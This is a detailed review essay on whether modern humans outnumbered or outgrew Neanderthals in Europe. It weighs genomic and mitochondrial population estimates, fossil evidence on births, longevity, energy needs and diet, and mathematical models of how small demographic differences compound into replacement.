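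The fourfold or fivefold gap in heterozygosity still does not give the ratio of people at the time of contact. With seven differences per 10,000 positions, the two copies of an average stretch of a modern human genome last shared an ancestor about 700,000 years ago. The modern human and Neanderthal lines may not yet have separated then, so much of the diversity that modern humans carried into Europe came from large populations that had lived in Africa long before. *Ancient genomics* puts the Neanderthal population at about a tenth of that of present-day humans, but this figure also reflects deep ancestry, and its resemblance to the tenfold estimate from stone tools is a coincidence.

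### Few Neanderthals, or many small groups?

Alan Rogers and colleagues argued in 2017 that the usual estimates of Neanderthal effective size were too low. They counted the mutations shared by each combination of Neanderthal, modern human and Denisovan genomes, rather than comparing the two copies within one genome, and estimated an effective size of about 15,000 for Neanderthals. (Denisovans were an extinct Asian population related to Neanderthals.) They explained the lower estimates by proposing that Neanderthals formed a large population divided into small, isolated groups, so that a single genome reflected mainly its own group.

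Fabrizio Mafessoni and Kay Prüfer replied that Rogers and colleagues had left out mutations found in only one of the populations, and that including them made a much smaller Neanderthal population fit the data better. These mutations are informative but the hardest to distinguish from sequencing errors, which usually appear in one genome at a time. In 2020 Rogers and other colleagues concluded that the Neanderthal population had been large at first and had later declined, which narrows the disagreement about its size at the time of the replacement.

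Subdivision remains a problem whichever estimate is right. PSMC curves for the Altai, Chagyrskaya and Vindija genomes all show the effective size falling about fivefold in the 20,000 years before each person's death. The three lived tens of thousands of years apart, so if the falls were real, the population would have had to collapse and recover repeatedly, with each collapse coming just before one of these people lived. Rogers offers a simpler explanation. A person's parents usually lived in the same group, so the person's two copies of a stretch of DNA had a good chance of sharing a recent ancestor. Copies that didn't share one traced back to people scattered across many groups, which made a shared ancestor less likely in any given earlier generation. The calculated size therefore falls towards the person's lifetime even if the number of people never changed. The reviewers' summary published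 by Peer Community In calls this the most reasonable explanation.

Rogers's estimate of the total population depends on whether local groups died out. If they never did, the observed heterozygosity implies an effective total of only about 3,600, which he thinks is implausibly low for a population that stretched from the Atlantic to Siberia. But if groups sometimes died out and neighbours resettled their land, many groups would have descended from the same few survivors, and diversity would have been low even in a large population. If local extinction was ten times as frequent as individual migration, the estimated total rises to 33,000. Both scenarios fit the data about equally well.

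The total Neanderthal population is uncertain by a factor of nine, which is almost as large as the numerical advantage researchers want to test. The same reasoning applies to modern humans. If their groups died out less often than Neanderthal groups, their genomes would be more diverse even if their population was no larger.

Estimates of the census size are no more precise. Bocquet-Appel and Degioanni (2013) put the total Neanderthal population at between 5,000 and 70,000 people, which is 2 to 27 times the effective size from the Goyet genome. *Blood groups of Neandertals and Denisova decrypted* gives the same maximum but assigns it to a warm period about 120,000 years ago, when Neanderthals lived in linked groups of about 20. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to the number alive when modern humans arrived.

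### The last Neanderthals

Most of the genomes in the table are too old to show what was happening around the time of contact, but mitochondrial DNA is available from many more individuals. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, combined ten new mitochondrial sequences with 49 published ones. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthal sequences belong to one branch, which reaches from Spain to the Caucasus and began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. Earlier European Neanderthals belonged to several older branches.

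Fotiadou and colleagues interpret this as a contraction during a severe cold period, followed by an expansion. In their archaeological database, Neanderthal sites from 70,000 to 60,000 years ago are most concentrated in southern France, and later sites are more widely spread. Because more sites survive from later periods, they repeatedly sampled 60 sites from each period. The later sites were still more widely spread, with the central 95% covering 47 degrees of longitude between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, compared with 32 degrees between 80,000 and 70,000. Cosimo Posth, who led the work, told Live Science, in *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*, that northern groups probably perished and a group already living in southwestern France survived and spread.

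Fotiadou and colleagues acknowledge that the mitochondrial tree alone cannot show whether the population collapsed or was always small. In any population, some maternal lines end when women have no daughters, and a small population loses its older lines quickly. Still, the rest of the genome fits a late expansion. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues estimate that the populations of the Goyet and Vindija women separated only about 54,000 years ago, although the two lived in Belgium and Croatia.

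The mitochondrial data also suggest a final decline. In Fotiadou and colleagues' reconstruction, the effective size falls sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reaches its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. Modern humans were at Ranis by then, and were arriving in France near the end of the fall. If the decline was real, it could have given modern humans a relative advantage even if their own population did not grow. But Rogers's objection to the PSMC curves may apply here too, since several of the sequences come from the same caves and neighbours tend to share recent ancestors. Mitochondrial DNA also behaves as a single stretch of genome, so it provides only one line of descent for reconstructing the whole population.

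The Goyet genome neither confirms nor rules out this decline. The woman lived around the time when it supposedly began, and heterozygosity falls too slowly to show a brief crash. If the effective size had fallen to 1,000 and stayed there for 2,500 years, only about 4% of the heterozygosity would have disappeared.

### Thorin

"Thorin", a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin, the French cave with the disputed modern human milk tooth, may be an exception to the uniform late population. *Evidence Of At Least Two Lineages Of Late Neanderthals In Europe Discovered* (2024) reports that earlier genetic studies had pointed to a single homogeneous population from Spain to Croatia. Ludovic Slimak and colleagues, who published Thorin's genome in 2024, concluded that his lineage separated from that of other late Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago and stayed apart for some 50,000 years. A high share of his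 genome was identical in the copies from both parents, which suggests that his group was small. If Slimak and colleagues are right, a population size calculated from the Vindija or Goyet genomes leaves out at least one other population in western Europe at the same time.

Thorin's age is uncertain. Radiocarbon dating puts him at 53,000 to 48,000 years old, near the limit of the method, but his mitochondrial DNA has so few mutations that molecular dating gives about 100,000 years. If he lived that long ago, he was an ordinary early Neanderthal, and his DNA can't show whether the last Neanderthals were isolated. Fotiadou and colleagues can't exclude this, because mutation rates may differ between branches and they have few well-dated individuals to check the older ones against.

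A child's tooth from Couvin in Belgium makes the younger date for Thorin somewhat more likely. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the tooth belongs to the same mitochondrial lineage as Thorin and has the same mismatch in dates. Its molecular age is over 100,000 years unless radiocarbon dates constrain the calculation, but animal bones from its layer are between about 50,000 and 44,000 years old, and the tooth is unlikely to have come from an older deposit. An unusually slow mutation rate in the lineage would explain both cases. It would also mean that people with this maternal line were living in Belgium as well as southeastern France, so they may have been less isolated than Thorin's genome alone suggests.

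### The Meuse Basin

Couvin is one of a dense cluster of Neanderthal sites along the Meuse and its tributaries in Belgium. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained DNA from 27 remains from this area and France. Some of the bones belonged to the same person, and Nature Asia reports at least 11 distinct individuals, although the paper describes the remains as 27 Neanderthals.

The Goyet woman had no excess of identical stretches of DNA longer than 10 centimorgans, so her parents were not close relatives. The same was true of the Vindija woman but not of the Siberian Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues conclude that western Neanderthals lived in larger or better-connected groups than those in the Altai. Lower-quality genomes from different Meuse sites differ little from one another, which supports the idea that groups were connected.

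*The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports almost no mating between close relatives "even up to the third-degree level", but this combines two results. The finding about mating rests on one high-quality genome. The third-degree limit comes from a test of whether the sampled individuals were related to each other, and none were. That would be surprising if they had all belonged to one small band, as many of the Chagyrskaya Neanderthals apparently did. But other Neanderthals butchered the people at Goyet, and chemical evidence suggests that the victims came from elsewhere, so the bones may not represent a single community.

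This evidence makes it less likely that the last Neanderthals, at least in Belgium, were a few inbred families, but it doesn't show that they were numerous. A small band can avoid inbreeding if its members find partners in other bands, and the effective population size estimated from the Goyet genome is no larger than the estimate from the Altai woman's. The evidence doesn't settle whether inbreeding contributed to extinction elsewhere.

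### How few were the newcomers?

The earliest modern humans in Europe were also few. Sümer and colleagues estimate a recent effective size of about 300 for the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň, which reflects a period much closer to the time of contact than the long-term figures in the table do. If the census size was three times the effective size, a plausible ratio for hunter-gatherers, the population was about 900 people, spread very thinly across Germany and Czechia.

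The founders of all populations outside Africa had already passed through a bottleneck. *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population* fits a demographic model to present-day genomes and estimates effective population sizes during the bottleneck of about 3,500 for the ancestors of Europeans, 1,800 for those of East Asians and 670 for those of Papuans. These estimates are close to the Neanderthal figures, and two are lower. They depend on the population history assumed in the model, and describe the ancestors of people alive today rather than the groups that died out in Europe. Still, they give no sign of a large migration out of Africa.

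The people of Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria provide less direct evidence. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that all 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia older than 40,000 years contain Neanderthal DNA. Four of these people, from Bacho Kiro and Peştera cu Oase in Romania, had Neanderthal ancestors only 4 to 10 generations back, but none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA had recent modern human ancestry.

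Unequal numbers could produce this asymmetry. Suppose 100 newcomers live among 1,000 Neanderthals, and five people from each side join the other and have children at the usual rate. About 5% of the newcomers' ancestry in the next generation will be Neanderthal, but only 0.5% of the Neanderthals' ancestry will be modern human. The pattern is therefore expected if modern humans were initially the minority, but it does not prove that they were. The same pattern would arise if mixed children usually grew up with modern humans, or if those raised by Neanderthals survived less well. In addition, most of the Neanderthals sampled come from Belgium and France, far from Bacho Kiro and Oase.

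### First contact or later?

DNA does not support the idea that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals when they first met in Europe. Recent effective population size has been estimated for only one early modern human group in Europe, and it was tiny. Signs of interbreeding in the Balkans are also consistent with modern humans being outnumbered there. They may still have outnumbered Neanderthals in particular valleys, since neither population was evenly spread.

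A later advantage is more plausible, but the genetic evidence for it is thin. The small share of Neanderthal DNA in people outside Africa today can't be used to calculate how many people of each kind lived in France 42,000 years ago. The Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly closer to the Vindija woman's than to the Goyet woman's, so Bossoms Mesa and colleagues infer that most of the mixing took place outside northwestern Europe. The share is also similar in Asia and Europe, which suggests that people acquired most of this DNA before the Asian and European populations separated.

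The best genetic evidence that the relative size of the two populations changed is a decline in Neanderthal numbers between 44,500 and 42,000 years ago, inferred from mitochondrial DNA, though this may be partly an effect of sampling. Growth among the modern humans who settled after 42,000 years ago would also have shifted the balance, but the evidence for it is mainly the spread of Aurignacian sites. Modern humans probably began as a minority in Europe, so if numbers helped them replace the Neanderthals, they must first have grown in number through births, survival or continued immigration.

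## Evidence from bones, diet and tools for a birth or survival advantage

Modern humans could have outgrown Neanderthals by having more children, keeping more of them alive, living longer as adults, or feeding more people from the same land. The most direct evidence would be the ages at which women gave birth and people died. Evidence about energy needs is the next most direct, because spare food increases a population only if it reaches mothers and children. Diet is less direct. The division of labour, clothing and weapons are the least direct, because they could affect births and survival only by changing what people ate, how much energy they used or how often they got hurt.

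The most direct evidence is also the scarcest. Many studies also compare Neanderthals with modern humans who lived thousands of years after the last Neanderthals, and who may have had advantages that the first arrivals lacked.

### Births and childhood

Women in recent mobile hunter-gatherer groups give birth every 3.7 years on average, according to *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* (Cerrito, Burkart and van Schaik, 2026). Shortening that interval by ten weeks would raise the number of births by about 5%. Nobody can yet look for such a difference between Neanderthals and modern humans in the fossils. Cerrito and colleagues list birth intervals among the facts still missing for every extinct human species.

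Evidence of weaning from teeth is a poor guide to birth spacing. Chemical traces in teeth show when an infant first ate something other than milk, and three studies of Neanderthal teeth put this at about six, seven and nine months. The most common age in modern humans is six months, so there is no sign of a large difference. But hunter-gatherer mothers today keep nursing until a child is about two and a half, and they may not conceive again until they stop, so two populations could introduce solid food at the same age and still finish weaning a year apart.

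The only estimates of when Neanderthal women first gave birth suggest that Neanderthals had a birth advantage. They come from cementum, a tissue that grows a new layer on tooth roots each year and can preserve traces of a pregnancy. Two individuals from Krapina in Croatia apparently had their first children at 15.5 and 16.6, compared with about 19 among recent nomadic foragers. Starting three years earlier leaves time for almost one extra child. However, these are only two people, and they lived about 130,000 years ago. Early births may also have been a response to early death, since mammals with short adult lives tend to mature early.

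Cerrito and colleagues conclude from recent work on teeth that Neanderthal children developed faster than modern human children. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* cites research that found no fundamental difference in the pace of growth. Even if Neanderthals grew faster, this could have either raised or lowered their numbers. People who mature sooner can have children sooner, but they need more food per day while growing, which might force their mothers to wait longer between births.

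### Adult survival

Longer adult lives give women more years to have children and give children more grandparents to help feed them. Caspari and Lee (2004), in *Older age becomes common late in human evolution*, examined fossil teeth for signs that adults had begun to live longer. They estimated ages from wear, counting people as young adults once their third molars had come through and as older adults from twice that age. They found 39 older adults for every 100 younger ones among Neanderthals, compared with 208 for every 100 among modern humans of the early Upper Palaeolithic.

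Taken literally, these ratios imply a very large difference in adult survival. Suppose younger adults are aged 20 to 40, older adults are over 40, and a share *s* of 20-year-olds live to 40. In a population of steady size, the ratio of older to younger adults among the dead is *s*/(1 − *s*). A ratio of 0.39 means that 28% of Neanderthals who reached 20 also reached 40, while 2.08 means that 68% of modern humans did. With a constant death rate and a birth every 3.7 years, the average Neanderthal woman who reached 20 would have about 3.1 children by 40, compared with about 4.5 for a modern human woman. At 3.1 births, about 65% of children must reach adulthood to keep the population from shrinking, and the share among recent hunter-gatherers is usually lower. Neanderthals lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, so the fossil collections probably contain too few of their older adults.

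Hawkes and O'Connell (2005), in *How old is human longevity?*, reached the same conclusion by calculating the ratio for living populations. It was 0.97 for Japanese macaques, 1.09 for chimpanzees and 1.12 for human hunter-gatherers. These species have very different lifespans, but the longer-lived ones also mature later, so the ratio hardly changes. A range from 0.39 to 2.08 in fossil samples therefore points to bias. Older people's bones survive less well, and people of different ages may die in different places or receive different burials. However, Hawkes and O'Connell counted the living, while a fossil collection contains the dead, among whom older adults should be more common. Their comparison therefore overstates how unusual the Upper Palaeolithic ratio is and understates how unusual the Neanderthal ratio is.

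The timing of the increase in longevity also weakens the case. According to a Scientific American report on the study, which covered 768 dental specimens, the increase came only about 30,000 years ago, some 10,000 years after the Neanderthals disappeared. In *Is human longevity a consequence of cultural change or modern biology?*, Caspari and Lee (2006) compared the longevity of Neanderthals in western Asia with that of early modern humans from the same region, who used similar Middle Palaeolithic tools. They found no significant difference and concluded that the later increase was cultural, not a biological trait of modern humans. If so, the modern humans who first met Neanderthals in Europe may not have had this advantage.

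In *Late Pleistocene adult mortality patterns and modern human establishment*, Trinkaus (2011) compared the proportions of adults who died before and after 40 among Neanderthals and other late archaic humans with those in two groups of early modern humans. He found little difference, even in Europe's early Upper Palaeolithic. According to Moseman, in *Short-Lived?*, only about a quarter of the adults in either population had reached their forties. Trinkaus concluded that any advantage modern humans had must have come from higher fertility or lower child mortality.

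That goes further than his evidence allows. Trinkaus thinks that his samples lack older people, perhaps because mobile groups left behind those who couldn't keep up. A bias that affects both samples can hide a difference between the populations, and so can small sample sizes. If there were 100 adults in each sample, and a quarter of the adults in each population lived past 40, chance alone would typically make the two samples' shares differ by about six percentage points. His result is good evidence against a fivefold change in the ratio, but not against a small difference in death rates, which could matter if it lasted for many generations.

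### Energy needs

People who need less food can feed more children with what they find. Froehle and Churchill (2009), in *Energetic Competition Between Neandertals and Anatomically Modern Humans*, estimated daily needs from 26 Neanderthal and 39 modern human skeletons. They first calculated the energy each person's body used at rest, in kilocalories per day, from weight and the average temperature of the site. For men the formula was:

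14.7 × weight in kilograms − 5.6 × temperature in °C + 735

They used a similar formula for women, then multiplied each result by an activity factor of 2.5 for men and 2.2 for women in cold climates, and 1.93 for men and 1.70 for women in temperate ones. The averages, in kilocalories per day, were as follows.

| | Neanderthals | Modern humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, cold climate | 4,701 | 4,414 | 287 |
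| Women, cold climate | 3,185 | 3,084 | 101 |
| Men, temperate climate | 3,439 | 3,163 | 276 |
| Women, temperate climate | 2,409 | 2,256 | 153 |

The difference comes from weight. Neanderthal men averaged 77.6 kilograms and modern human men 68.5, and by this formula each extra kilogram adds about 37 kilocalories to the daily needs of a man in a cold climate. The modern humans in the cold group lived at colder sites than the Neanderthals, which narrows the gap. Froehle and Churchill expect the gap to reach about 350 kilocalories for men and 150 for women at equal temperatures.

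A Neanderthal man and woman together would need 7,886 kilocalories in the cold and 5,848 in temperate climates, compared with 7,498 and 5,419 for a modern human man and woman. The same food would therefore support 5–8% more modern human adults. This increase in carrying capacity could explain only a tiny part of a tenfold difference in numbers.

Froehle and Churchill also considered how the energy saving could affect births. A group of four modern human men and four modern human women would need 1,500 to 2,000 fewer kilocalories a day than the same group of Neanderthals. Nursing an infant takes up to about 500 kilocalories a day, so the saving could meet the extra needs of three or four nursing mothers. This assumes that men, who account for 70–75% of the saving, passed their share on to women and children. If they shared nothing, the women's saving of 400 to 600 kilocalories would cover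 nursing for about one infant.

These figures assume that both populations were equally active. Raising the activity factor for modern human men in the cold from 2.5 to 2.66 would eliminate the gap between them and Neanderthal men. Hunting small, scattered animals could have raised their activity that much, although modern humans' longer legs and narrower trunks may have reduced the energy they used in walking. If heavier muscles helped Neanderthals kill large animals at close range, the food gained may also have offset the extra energy those muscles used. Steven Kuhn and Mary Stiner, archaeologists who have written on Neanderthal foraging, called energy estimates of this kind "highly relative, gross and oft-revised".

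The skeletons are also far apart in time. The study dates 35 of its 39 modern humans to between 20,000 and 39,000 years ago. The oldest from Europe are 31,000 years old, so the study includes no modern human from the time of contact with Neanderthals there. Its Neanderthals are 36,000 to 150,000 years old, and nine are at least 100,000 years old.

Cold itself gives less reason to expect a difference. Snodgrass and Leonard (2009) report in *Neandertal Energetics Revisited* that 284 indigenous Siberians used 7–10% more energy at rest than expected for their weight. If modern humans in Ice Age Europe adapted in the same way, they too needed extra energy to live in the cold. Neanderthals may have needed more if they had poorer clothing, but their clothes have not survived.

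### Diet

A wider diet can raise the number of people an area supports and reduce deaths in years when the main prey is scarce. In *Nutritional ecology and the human demography of Neandertal extinction* (2005), Bryan Hockett and Jonathan Haws proposed that Neanderthals relied too heavily on large land mammals and missed nutrients that a more varied diet supplies. They argued that modern human mothers were therefore healthier and lost fewer infants. Few other dietary arguments lead directly to births and deaths, but Hockett and Haws inferred infant mortality from diet. No one has measured it in Neanderthals, because infant bones seldom survive in large enough numbers.

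Most of the evidence for a wider modern human diet is late. Froehle and Churchill cite work by Stiner and others showing a gradual rise in small mammals and birds from the early Aurignacian onwards. Chemical signs of regular fish-eating appear in modern humans between 28,000 and 20,000 years ago, and barbed points suitable for fishing appear in Europe only after 24,000 years ago. People may also have turned to small animals because other food was short, since small animals take a lot of work for little meat. Stiner's argument about tortoises and hares is that crowding caused the change in diet. If so, small game is evidence that the population had already grown, and can't explain why it began to grow.

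Isotopes record more directly what individuals ate. Bone collagen contains nitrogen from the protein a person ate over roughly the last ten years of life, and the share of the heavier form of nitrogen rises with each step up the food chain. Carbon isotopes help distinguish between food sources. Fabre, Condemi and colleagues (2011), in *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans*, assembled published isotope values for 19 Neanderthals, 61 modern humans and 519 reindeer, horses and bovids. They used a computer model to find mixtures of three kinds of food that would reproduce the human values. Across the whole dataset, Neanderthals and modern humans from the period of overlap had similar mixtures, while modern humans from the later, colder period had a different one.

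The evidence for similar diets is weaker than it first appears. The two populations differed significantly in southwestern Europe, although the modern human sample there was a single individual. Fabre and colleagues report that the diets matched in cold environments, but two of the three tests met the study's own threshold for a significant difference. Different species can also have similar isotope values, so two groups could have hunted different animals and still produced the same result.

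If their diets matched, Neanderthals and modern humans depended on the same food, which is a condition for competitive exclusion. But a matching diet would give neither side an advantage, and it would count against the idea that the first modern humans in Europe succeeded by eating a wider range of foods. The difference in diet appears among modern humans who had no contact with Neanderthals.

### Labour, clothing and weapons

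Among recent hunter-gatherers, men usually hunt large animals while women and children gather plants, catch small game and make clothes. Kuhn and Stiner argued in *What's a Mother to Do?* (2006) that Neanderthals lacked this division of labour. They found few traces of the work that women and children usually do in recent societies, and inferred that the whole group took part in hunting large animals. Dividing the work would help a population to grow, because the group has other food when a hunt fails and exposes fewer mothers and children to dangerous prey.

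Dividing the work could also save energy. If Neanderthal women had been as active as men in the cold, with an activity factor of 2.5 instead of 2.2, each would have needed about 430 more kilocalories a day. That is over four times the difference that Froehle and Churchill calculated for women in cold climates. However, no bone or tool shows directly who hunted, and plant foods and baskets rarely survive. Modern human men and women of the Upper Palaeolithic had equally robust leg bones, which suggests that women travelled about as much as men. Much of the evidence for specialised work again comes from later in the Upper Palaeolithic.

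Better clothing could have let modern humans keep a lighter build in the cold and lose fewer children to it. Bone awls, which can pierce hides for sewing, appear in Russia and farther west by about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, but they also occur in the Châtelperronian, which Neanderthals may have made. Eyed needles appear in eastern Europe only around 35,000 to 30,000 years ago. Spears thrown from a distance could also have helped, by reducing injuries to hunters, and points that may have tipped such weapons date back as far as 77,000 years in Africa. But the arm and shoulder bones of modern humans in Europe show possible signs of regular throwing only in the Gravettian, well after the replacement.

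### Were Neanderthals worse at anything visible?

In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) mainly criticize comparisons of Neanderthals with later people. They reviewed 11 explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, including inferior hunting, a narrow diet, small social networks and limited capacity for innovation. To exclude inventions made after the Neanderthals had disappeared, they compared them only with modern humans who lived in Africa and southwestern Asia between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. They found no adequate archaeological support for any of the 11 explanations.

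Neanderthals hunted large game successfully in many environments, and at several sites they also ate birds, rabbits, aquatic foods and plants. They carried stone about as far as their African contemporaries did, which undermines the claim that modern humans had wider networks to rely on in bad years. As early as 200,000 years ago, they made pitch from birch bark to glue stone flakes to handles, which required careful control of heat and air. Villa and Roebroeks prefer to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance by their low population density, interbreeding and absorption by a growing number of immigrants.

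The rule Villa and Roebroeks use corrects a real error, but it leaves modern humans in Europe, the people who matter most, out of the comparison. They also set aside most of the disputed tool styles from 45,000 to 35,000 years ago because nobody is sure who made them. Their review is therefore good evidence that modern humans had no obvious superiority before they reached Europe, but weaker evidence about the groups that settled there after 42,000 years ago.

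Evidence that Neanderthals could do something also does not show how often they did it. At Combe Grenal in France, small blades make up about 5% of the stone tools in two Neanderthal layers, and Villa and Roebroeks acknowledge that modern humans differed in how many they made, not in the skill itself. Frequency is what matters for population growth. A group that eats rabbits every week gets much more food from them than a group that eats them once a year, though both leave rabbit bones.

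Some specialists still see a difference in ability. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* discusses a 2014 interview with Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London, who accepts that recent finds have narrowed the behavioural gap but thinks it has not closed. However, one population can outgrow another without being more able. Villa and Roebroeks point out that the first farmers in Europe displaced hunter-gatherers who were no less intelligent. The farmers had a large demographic advantage because their way of life fed more people per square kilometre.

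The Levant, on the eastern Mediterranean, provides the best test of whether modern humans had an inborn advantage. They lived there between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago, but the only human fossils from the next 30,000 years or so belong to Neanderthals. Two early modern human men from Skhul, in Israel, weighed an estimated 66 and 70 kilograms, compared with 75 for a later Neanderthal man from Amud, in the same region. By Froehle and Churchill's method, the Skhul men needed about 200 fewer kilocalories a day than he did. If the gap in the modern human fossil record is real, lighter bodies were not enough to keep modern humans in the region, and whatever helped them later in Europe was probably something they had learned or invented since.

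## How small differences in births and deaths add up

Fossils and tools neither show nor rule out that modern humans had more children than Neanderthals or kept more of them alive. A difference too small to detect from them could still have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals, because it compounds from one generation to the next.

### The ratio formula

Suppose modern humans grow at a rate *a* per year and Neanderthals at a rate *b*. After *t* years the first population has multiplied by e^(at) and the second by e^(bt), where e is about 2.718. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals:

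ratio after *t* years = starting ratio × e^(dt), where d = a − b

Only the growth-rate difference *d* affects how the ratio changes. Modern humans gain on Neanderthals equally fast whether they grow by 0.2% a year while Neanderthals stay level, or stay level while Neanderthals shrink by 0.2% a year.

For modern humans to go from 1% of the total to 99%, the ratio has to rise 9,801-fold, from 1/99 to 99. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the change takes 9.2/d years. The table gives the difference needed for several periods. The first two periods are the shortest and longest estimates of the overlap in France and northern Spain.

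| Time from 1% to 99% (years) | Difference per year | Difference per 25-year generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.66% | 18% |
| 2,900 | 0.32% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 0.18% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 2.3% |
| 23,000 | 0.04% | 1% |

If nothing else differed, shortening the average hunter-gatherer birth interval of 3.7 years by ten weeks would be enough for replacement in 5,000 years. Replacement in 1,400 years would require shortening it by nearly seven months.

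A larger starting population speeds replacement much less than a lasting difference in growth rates. Starting with ten times as many people shortens replacement by 2.3/d years, where d is the yearly growth-rate difference and 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. At a difference of 0.18% a year, that is about 1,250 years, so replacement takes 3,750 years instead of 5,000. Doubling the growth-rate difference would shorten it by 2,500 years. A larger starting population also cannot make up for slower growth. If Neanderthals had grown 0.18% a year faster than modern humans, they would have caught up with a tenfold majority of modern humans in 1,250 years and then overtaken them.

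In *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018) found that starting numbers also mattered little in a simulation that included chance. They placed 100 bands in a line, with Neanderthals at one end and modern humans at the other. Whenever a band died, its two neighbours competed to fill the gap. A species that won 55% of its contests with the other almost always took over the whole line, whether it began with 30 bands or 70. With even odds, however, its chance of taking over equalled its starting share.

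Total population size makes little difference either, as long as the two populations are mixed together. Neves (2011), in *Interbreeding conditions for explaining Neandertal DNA in living humans*, assumes that each modern human has 1 + h children for every child a Neanderthal has, so the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals is multiplied by 1 + h each generation. If the two populations start out equal and h is 1%, a combined population of 1,000 is down to its last Neanderthal after about 690 generations. A population of 10,000 takes about 930 generations, only a third longer.

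The formula still holds when a shared food supply limits growth, as long as it reduces both populations' growth rates by the same amount, because *d* then stays the same. Since the total can't keep rising, the losing population shrinks in number as well as in share. Flores derives the formula this way in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, assuming equal birth rates. He calculates that a death rate 0.3–0.8% lower for modern humans would explain Neanderthal extinction in 5,000 to 10,000 years.

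That figure is too small, because Flores defines the extinction time as the time the ratio of the two populations takes to change by a factor of e. If the populations started out equal, Neanderthals would still make up 27% of the total at that point. For modern humans to go from 1% to 99% of the total in the same period, the difference in death rates would have to be 9.2 times as large, or about 3–7%.

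### Zubrow's 2%

The most quoted result of this kind, from the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow, is that about 2% higher mortality would have eliminated the Neanderthals in some 30 generations. Writers often cite a chapter he published in 1989 for it, but Roberts and Bricher (2018), in *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics*, describe two models and attribute the 2% figure to the second.

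The 1989 model had four groups of settings, which were the populations' starting sizes, their starting growth rates, the rate at which one replaced the other, and the probability that they met. Contact always harmed the Neanderthals. Zubrow ran the model more than 300 times with different values, and the Neanderthals almost always disappeared between 2,500 and 7,500 years after first contact. Only a small set of values let both populations last for a reasonable number of generations. The second model, from 2000, added age structure, relative fertility and mortality rates. When the populations were in direct contact and Neanderthal mortality was about 2% higher, the Neanderthals disappeared in 1,000 to 7,500 years.

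A 2% loss per generation can't by itself eliminate a population in 30 generations, because about 55% of the population would remain (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). Reducing 10,000 people to one in that time would require each generation to be about 26% smaller than the one before. Something other than the 2% must cause nearly all of the loss, and in Zubrow's models the obvious candidate is contact with modern humans. Roberts and Bricher note that he didn't give the equations of the 1989 model, so readers can't calculate how much contact contributed. The omission matters less at the slow end of his range, where a 2% loss per generation over 7,500 years, or 300 generations, would by itself reduce 10,000 people to about 23.

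The time to replacement also depends on what "2% higher mortality" means. If it means two extra deaths a year for every 100 people, the difference is large. The Neanderthal population loses 40% of its members each generation, and 10,000 people die out in about 460 years, even without contact with modern humans. If it means a death rate of 4.08% a year instead of 4%, the growth rates differ by only 0.08% a year, and modern humans take about 11,500 years to go from 1% to 99% of the combined population.

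Zubrow concluded from the 1989 model that the Neanderthals disappeared because they were few and had competitors, not because they lacked adaptive traits. His own assumptions make this hard to accept, because if every meeting harms one side, the other has an advantage, even if the model doesn't specify what it is.

### A slight fall in fertility

Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, used a model without modern humans to test how small a change could have eliminated the Neanderthals. They started with 35,000 women and girls, half of the highest published estimate of the total population, and divided them among southern, northern and eastern groups. For each simulated year, they multiplied the number of females of each age by the survival rate for that age, moved the survivors up one year, and added the newborn girls. A few 16- to 18-year-olds moved between groups.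 The researchers took average rates from recent hunter-gatherers and great apes, and varied the actual rates randomly around those averages each year.

The population stayed roughly level with these averages. Degioanni and colleagues then lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20, who were having their first children, and ran each version 10,000 times.

| Daughters per woman aged 18–20 per year | Change | Runs ending in extinction | Average time to extinction (years) |
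|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1415 | None | 26% | Not given |
| 0.1376 | −2.7% | 53% | 11,242 |
| 0.1350 | −5% | 75% | 7,134 |
| 0.1300 | −8% | 93% | 4,811 |

The study became known for the finding that a 2.7% fall leads to extinction within 10,000 years, and an 8% fall within 4,000. As the table shows, the smaller fall eliminated the population in only about half of the runs, and both average times are longer than the headline figures. (One list of settings in the paper also gives young eastern women a starting fertility of 0.17, which would make their first cut 19%.)

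"Extinction" in this model means falling below 5,000, a seventh of the starting number. Degioanni and colleagues treat this as a point of no return. But some published estimates put the entire Neanderthal population as low as 5,000, so by this standard the Neanderthals may have been close to extinction for much of their history.

A population that loses only about 0.5% per generation shrinks sevenfold in 10,000 years. In the model, women aged 18 to 20 have roughly a sixth of all daughters, so cutting their fertility by 2.7% lowers total births by about 0.4%. At that rate the population takes about 11,000 years to shrink sevenfold, almost exactly the simulations' average. The result therefore comes from compounding and has little to do with anything specific to Neanderthals.

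Infant survival had a larger effect because it applies to the children of all mothers. Lowering it by 0.4%, from 72.0% to 71.7%, eliminated the population in 10,000 years, and lowering it by 1% did so in almost 6,000. Degioanni and colleagues tested the 0.4% reduction separately from the fall in fertility, although the news release published in Popular Archaeology as *Declining fertility rates may explain Neanderthal extinction, suggests new model* (2019) describes it as an addition to that fall. Their report that a 5% fall in infant survival caused extinction in 20 years must be a mistake, because even if every baby had died for 20 years, the model's survival rates would have left well over 5,000 older girls and women alive.

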